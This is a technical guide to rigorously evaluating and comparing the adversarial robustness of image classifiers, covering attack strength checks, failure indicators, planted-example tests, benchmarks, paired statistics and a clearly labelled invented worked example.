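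A comparison of model sizes should report at least two results, one with the same training recipe for each model and one with the same compute. With the same recipe, the larger network uses more compute, so the smaller one may be able to match it with longer training or more data.

### Seeds, checkpoints and budgets

Each network needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can be unusually good or bad. Five runs per network are enough for a rough estimate of the variation. The report should give the result of every run, since an average can hide an unstable one.

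Choosing which epoch's weights to keep requires images outside the test set. The epoch that scores best on the test set does so partly by chance, so choosing on it inflates the final score. The attack used for selection must also be strong, since selecting by PGD favoured TRADES epochs in which PGD had failed. An adaptive attack with a logit-based loss, followed by Square Attack, on 1,000 held-out images would catch such failures.

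A fair comparison tests networks at several perturbation budgets, at least one of which leaves every network's accuracy well above zero. This prevents a floor effect, in which scores are too close to zero to compare. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, AutoAttack left nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so the study used a simpler and weaker attack for its main results. A weaker attack spreads the scores out, but part of the spread may arise because it overestimates some networks' robustness more than others'. Keeping the strong attack and reducing the budget spreads the scores out without adding that error.

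The resulting curve of robust accuracy against budget has a useful property. The area under the true curve equals the average of d, the length of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on an image:

∫₀^∞ R(ε) dε = E[d]

The area under the curve summarises robustness without depending on a single perturbation budget. But it mixes clean accuracy with resistance to perturbations, so it should accompany the curve.

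### Attacking until every curve is flat

The attack should use both cross-entropy and at least one loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, such as DLR or MIFPE. Cross-entropy fails when the loss is zero, and scale-invariant losses have failures of their own. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran the adaptive PGD from AutoAttack on published defences, with cross-entropy and with DLR. For defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% under cross-entropy and 0% under DLR. For a defence that rejects suspicious images, it was 2% under cross-entropy and 20% under DLR. That defence gives almost equal scores to all classes when an image is unlike its training data, which makes the denominator in DLR extremely small.

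The number of steps and random starts should then increase until accuracy stops falling on every network. More steps help an attack that is still making progress, while more starts help if it gets stuck. In practice, this can stop when doubling either number lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points on each network. If the wide network needs 400 steps and the narrow one needs 50, both should get 400.

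Lee and Chandrakasan gave each attack the same amount of computation, which is right for comparing attacks. But when comparing networks, stopping the attack early favours whichever network takes longer to attack.

### Different kinds of attack

Attacks without gradients and attacks transferred from other networks can reveal gradient masking, but they are too weak to use alone. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that such attacks succeeded on 9% to almost 100% of images against an ordinary 50-layer residual network, but on only 1% to 4% against a robust one. For robust networks, a comparison based on these attacks would therefore show little more than clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues also found that perturbations made on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones, so transferred attacks on an ordinary network should be made on other ordinary networks.

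The researcher should also design an attack against each type of network, using everything known about how it works. For example, if a regulariser smooths the loss around each training image, the attack might start further from the image. The researcher should put the same effort into attacking the baseline, or the new method will look worse only because it was attacked harder.

As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Averaging accuracy over attacks, or reporting it for the strongest attack alone, overestimates robustness because different attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the share of images on which both fail can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. AutoAttack reduces computation by running each attack only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

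### Signs that an attack has failed

The six automatic checks that Chen and colleagues ran come from Pintor and colleagues, who call them indicators of attack failure. Each one corresponds to a known problem and a repair:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | Replace the faulty part with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
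| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, for tiny random changes to the image | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
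| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the complete target |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions run on a small sample of images before the attack, because either problem would make the full attack pointless. The checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure run on all the images afterwards. If none of these checks finds a problem and the attack still fails, the last check is an unconstrained attack.

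Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming error, in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the image from the last step even if only an earlier one had fooled the network. Incomplete optimisation also explained some large errors. An ensemble of networks had 48% accuracy under its original test of 10 PGD steps, but 0% with 100 steps. The indicator for incomplete optimisation had triggered on every image in the original test.

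Researchers comparing sizes or regularisers should report how often each indicator triggers on each network. If the indicator for incomplete optimisation triggers on 3% of images for the narrow network and 20% for the wide one, the wide network's score is probably more inflated, even if both percentages look tolerable.

The unconstrained attack is the hardest indicator to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six recent robust networks, and it triggered for all six because the attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images. They concluded that the robustness scores were unreliable. On one of the six, a network by Carmon and colleagues, the attack failed for three or four images. But Gomes attacked a network from Carmon and colleagues' paper with unlimited PGD and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The trigger may therefore reflect how Pintor and colleagues ran the attack more than anything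 about the network.

The check can also miss masking. Gomes found that unlimited PGD also reduced the feature-scattering defence's accuracy to 0%, even though ordinary PGD overestimated its robustness by 28.5 points compared with AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues themselves warn that a stronger attack may exist even when nothing triggers in a test.

AutoAttack itself warns the user when a network's output is random, when its gradients are zero, or when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the accuracy under the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added the Square Attack warning because of one defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so has a very jagged loss surface. The defence's reported accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 starts instead of one. Pintor and colleagues got a similar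 figure, 9% on 100 images, by averaging gradients and taking more steps.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators only detect problems that someone has already described. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more general test, in which the researcher plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

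1. Sample random images well inside the perturbation budget, and a smaller set exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that separates the inner images from the edge images. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
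5. Attack the new classifier from the original image, with exactly the attack under test.

Every edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should succeed. The score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The rescaling matters when comparing models of different sizes, because large logits can cause an attack to fail, and the new classifier should reproduce that failure. The new classifier has only two classes, so an attack that uses the DLR loss has to switch to the margin loss.

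Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences that stronger attacks had broken, including two that they broke themselves. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13. One attack scored only 0.04. The code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

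In one of the two misses, the evaluation used a sound attack but gave it the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the new classifier is always right on the original image, so its prediction matches the correct label. In the other miss, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

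Random guessing therefore serves as a control, with about as many tries as the attack has steps. The test is informative only if the attack does much better. The test is harder with more inner images, fewer edge images, or a decision boundary closer to the edge. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, or if random guessing does nearly as well when it does, the attack has failed the test.

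To compare two networks, the researcher should set the test's difficulty so that random guessing succeeds equally often on both. If an attack scores 0.99 on the narrow network and 0.85 on the wide one, its results do not support a claim that the wide one is more robust. High scores on both are better evidence but not conclusive, because the planted examples are at random positions and the original network's adversarial examples may be harder to reach.

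### How AutoAttack can fail

AutoAttack is a good default, but it can overestimate robustness by a wide margin even on a network with no obvious obstacle to gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and briefly trained only that front end on adversarial examples. The combined network was fully differentiable, and a direct connection from input to output should have helped gradients pass through. The front end changed images very little, so an attacker who knew about it could ignore it and attack the classifier directly.

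They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a classifier that already had weak adversarial training. They also tested an ensemble of three such networks that picks one at random for each prediction. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean | Gradient attacks in AutoAttack | After Square Attack | Attack that ignores the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
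| Random ensemble | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

For the single network, AutoAttack overestimated accuracy by at least 25.8 points. Square Attack lowered accuracy by 51.4 points, far more than the 0.2 that triggers the warning, so a careful reader would have known to investigate. The ensemble is more worrying because its randomness made Square Attack ineffective too. AutoAttack warns about random networks and recommends a special version for them, but that version contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to it.

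*RobustBench* does not accept random networks, so the ensemble could not have appeared on the leaderboard. But a network can be random by accident if someone leaves it in training mode. Dropout, which switches off random units, then stays active, and the network behaves much like a random ensemble.

Testing a range of attack budgets, including a very large one, would also have revealed the problem with little extra compute. For front-end networks, measured accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and stayed above zero even when the attack could change every pixel to any value, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. Someone comparing plain networks of different widths is unlikely to see such an extreme case. A regulariser trained against an attack is a more plausible source of the same problem.

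### Benchmarks of attacks

Papers that introduce a new attack usually claim that it beats earlier ones, but they often test it on different networks and with more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 attacks under equal conditions. Many of these attacks exist in several software libraries, so the tests covered 102 implementations and over 800 configurations. *AttackBench* limited the total number of forward and backward passes through the network rather than the number of steps, because a limit on steps can hide extra work within each step.

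They score each attack against an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let S be the area under an attack's curve of accuracy against budget, S* the area for the best attack, a the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best attack reaches 0%. The score is

( a·ε₀ − S ) / ( a·ε₀ − S* )

An attack that always matches the best one scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. If a = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, S = 0.4 and S* = 0.3, the score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

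Cinà and colleagues found that very few attacks consistently beat the rest. Different implementations of the same attack also gave noticeably different results, and five contained programming errors. A paper should therefore name the library and version as well as the attack.

The probability margin attack is a recent candidate for a strong single attack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the difference in probability between the best wrong class and the correct class as the loss:

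p_max − p_y

They report that it consistently beat other single attacks on 29 of the most robust networks on *RobustBench*, all of which had adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that most networks with L-infinity adversarial training are underconfident, so they rarely have zero loss. Ordinary networks often do, and when that happens the gradient of this loss vanishes too, because p_max is close to zero and p_y is close to 1. Anyone who uses this loss to compare ordinary and regularised networks should rescale the logits first.

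An attack that beats other single attacks does not necessarily beat AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues mention an automated search for attacks that outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Croce and colleagues promised to adopt any standard attack that consistently beats AutoAttack with a similar amount of computation, but none of these studies shows that such an attack exists. For now, the best choice is to use AutoAttack together with a newer single attack and an attack designed for the networks being tested.

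### Statistics for paired comparisons

The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n test images is

√( A(1 − A) / n )

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test images and 0.5 with 10,000. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large. If two networks are tested on separate images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 2.0 points with 1,000 images each and 0.6 with 10,000 each.

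Testing both networks on the same images is more precise, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Let b be the share of images that only the first network withstands, and c the share that only the second withstands. The difference in accuracy is b − c, with standard error

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Images on which the networks agree don't affect the difference. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, uses only the images on which they disagree and checks whether these split evenly between the networks.

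This error applies only to the two trained networks being compared. A general claim about width or a regulariser also has to account for variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one run of each network, even with ten thousand images.

Small samples also make it easier to miss failures in the attack. If a failure affects one image in ten, a check on ten images has a 35% chance of missing it. Published margins need checking too. Boytsov and colleagues give the ensemble's 90.8% a 99% margin of 2.5 points, but for their 500 images, 2.5 points is the 95% margin and the 99% margin is 3.3. The correction doesn't matter for a gap of over 70 points, but it could matter when two networks are 3 points apart.

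### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a wide network is more robust than a narrow one after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. She tries 12 settings for each, trains five runs of each with its best setting, and selects the epoch with a strong attack on held-out images. At 8/255, the average accuracies on 10,000 test images are:

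| Attack | Narrow | Wide | Wide network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.0 | 54.0 | 4.0 |
| PGD, 400 steps, 10 starts | 49.5 | 51.9 | 2.4 |
| All attacks, worst case per image | 47.6 | 49.0 | 1.4 |

The 20-step attack scores 0.98 on the planted-example test for the narrow network but only 0.88 for the wide one, so she discards the 4-point lead. The final set of attacks scores 0.99 for both networks, where random guessing would score 0.20. Doubling the steps and starts again lowers each network's accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

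For one pair of runs, the 10,000 images divide as follows:

| | Wide withstands | Wide fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow withstands | 4,200 | 520 |
| Narrow fails | 660 | 4,620 |

The wide network leads by 660 − 520 = 140 images, or 1.4 points. The paired standard error is √((0.118 − 0.0002)/10,000), or 0.34 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate images would give a standard error of 0.71 points, and the lead would barely be distinguishable from zero.

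Next she looks at variation between runs. The narrow network's five accuracies are 47.2, 47.9, 47.5, 47.8 and 47.6, and the wide one's are 48.6, 49.3, 49.1, 48.7 and 49.3. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.19 points. Combining this with the 0.34-point error from the images gives √(0.34² + 0.19²), or about 0.39, so the lead is between roughly 0.6 and 2.2 points. This range is slightly wider than necessary, because averaging five runs also removes part of the error from the images.

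She then repeats the full set of attacks at other budgets:

| Budget | Narrow | Wide | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 79.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| 4/255 | 64.0 | 66.9 | 2.9 |
| 8/255 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 1.4 |
| 12/255 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| 16/255 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 0.1 |

The wide network's lead is largest on clean images and shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. At 8/255, the narrow network keeps 60.3% of its correct classifications (47.6/79.0) and the wide one keeps 59.0%. Finally, she trains the narrow network on more images until it has used as much compute as the wide one. This raises its accuracy at 8/255 from 47.6% to 48.7% and cuts the wide network's lead to 0.3 points, which is within the 0.8-point margin of error.

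She concludes that widening this network raises robust accuracy by about 1.4 points because the wide network classifies more clean images correctly. Widening doesn't make those classifications harder to overturn, and the wide network has no clear advantage at equal compute. The 1.4-point lead would be false only if the final attacks still missed adversarial examples for at least 1.4 points more images on the wide network than on the narrow one. Verified bounds could rule that out, but verifiers can't yet handle networks of this size trained this way.

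### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares sizes or regularisers should report:

- the norm, the budgets and the measure chosen in advance
- what stayed the same between networks, and how many settings the researcher tried for each
- every training run, with its clean accuracy
- the attack and the images used to select the epoch
- each attack's loss, steps, starts, library and version
- accuracy against the number of steps and starts, for each network
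- worst-case accuracy per image over all attacks, at each budget
- the failure indicators, AutoAttack's warnings and the planted-example scores, for each network
- the paired difference, with errors from both images and runs

### When the full protocol is too expensive

The main objection to this protocol is the computation it requires. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the network took to train, and the protocol adds more budgets, seeds and attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes a common compromise, saving computation by leaving FAB out of AutoAttack and taking 40 steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than on *RobustBench*. The paper argues that its comparisons are unaffected because every network faced the same settings, but the same settings can produce different errors on different networks.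 Running the full AutoAttack on a few hundred images per network would give a rough check, although a sample that size could miss small differences.

It is better to save compute by testing fewer images than by weakening the attack. Using 1,000 images instead of 10,000 cuts compute by 90% and raises the standard error by a known amount, from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points at 70% accuracy. Weakening the attack adds a bias of unknown size, which may favour one network and is not reflected in the standard error.

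The comparison can use as few as two perturbation budgets, as long as neither brings the networks' accuracy near 0%. It can also start with a fast attack, such as Lee and Chandrakasan's 45-gradient attack. If that brings both networks to 0% at some budget, no further testing is necessary at that budget. The indicators that need only ten images and a planted-example test on about a hundred add little computation.

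For large networks, repeating the training run takes more compute than any other part of the protocol. A researcher who can train the largest size only once can repeat the smaller ones and use their variation as a rough guide, though the largest network may vary more. However much compute is available, the protocol should include attacks with both a logit-based loss and cross-entropy, and a check that every network's accuracy under attack has stopped falling.
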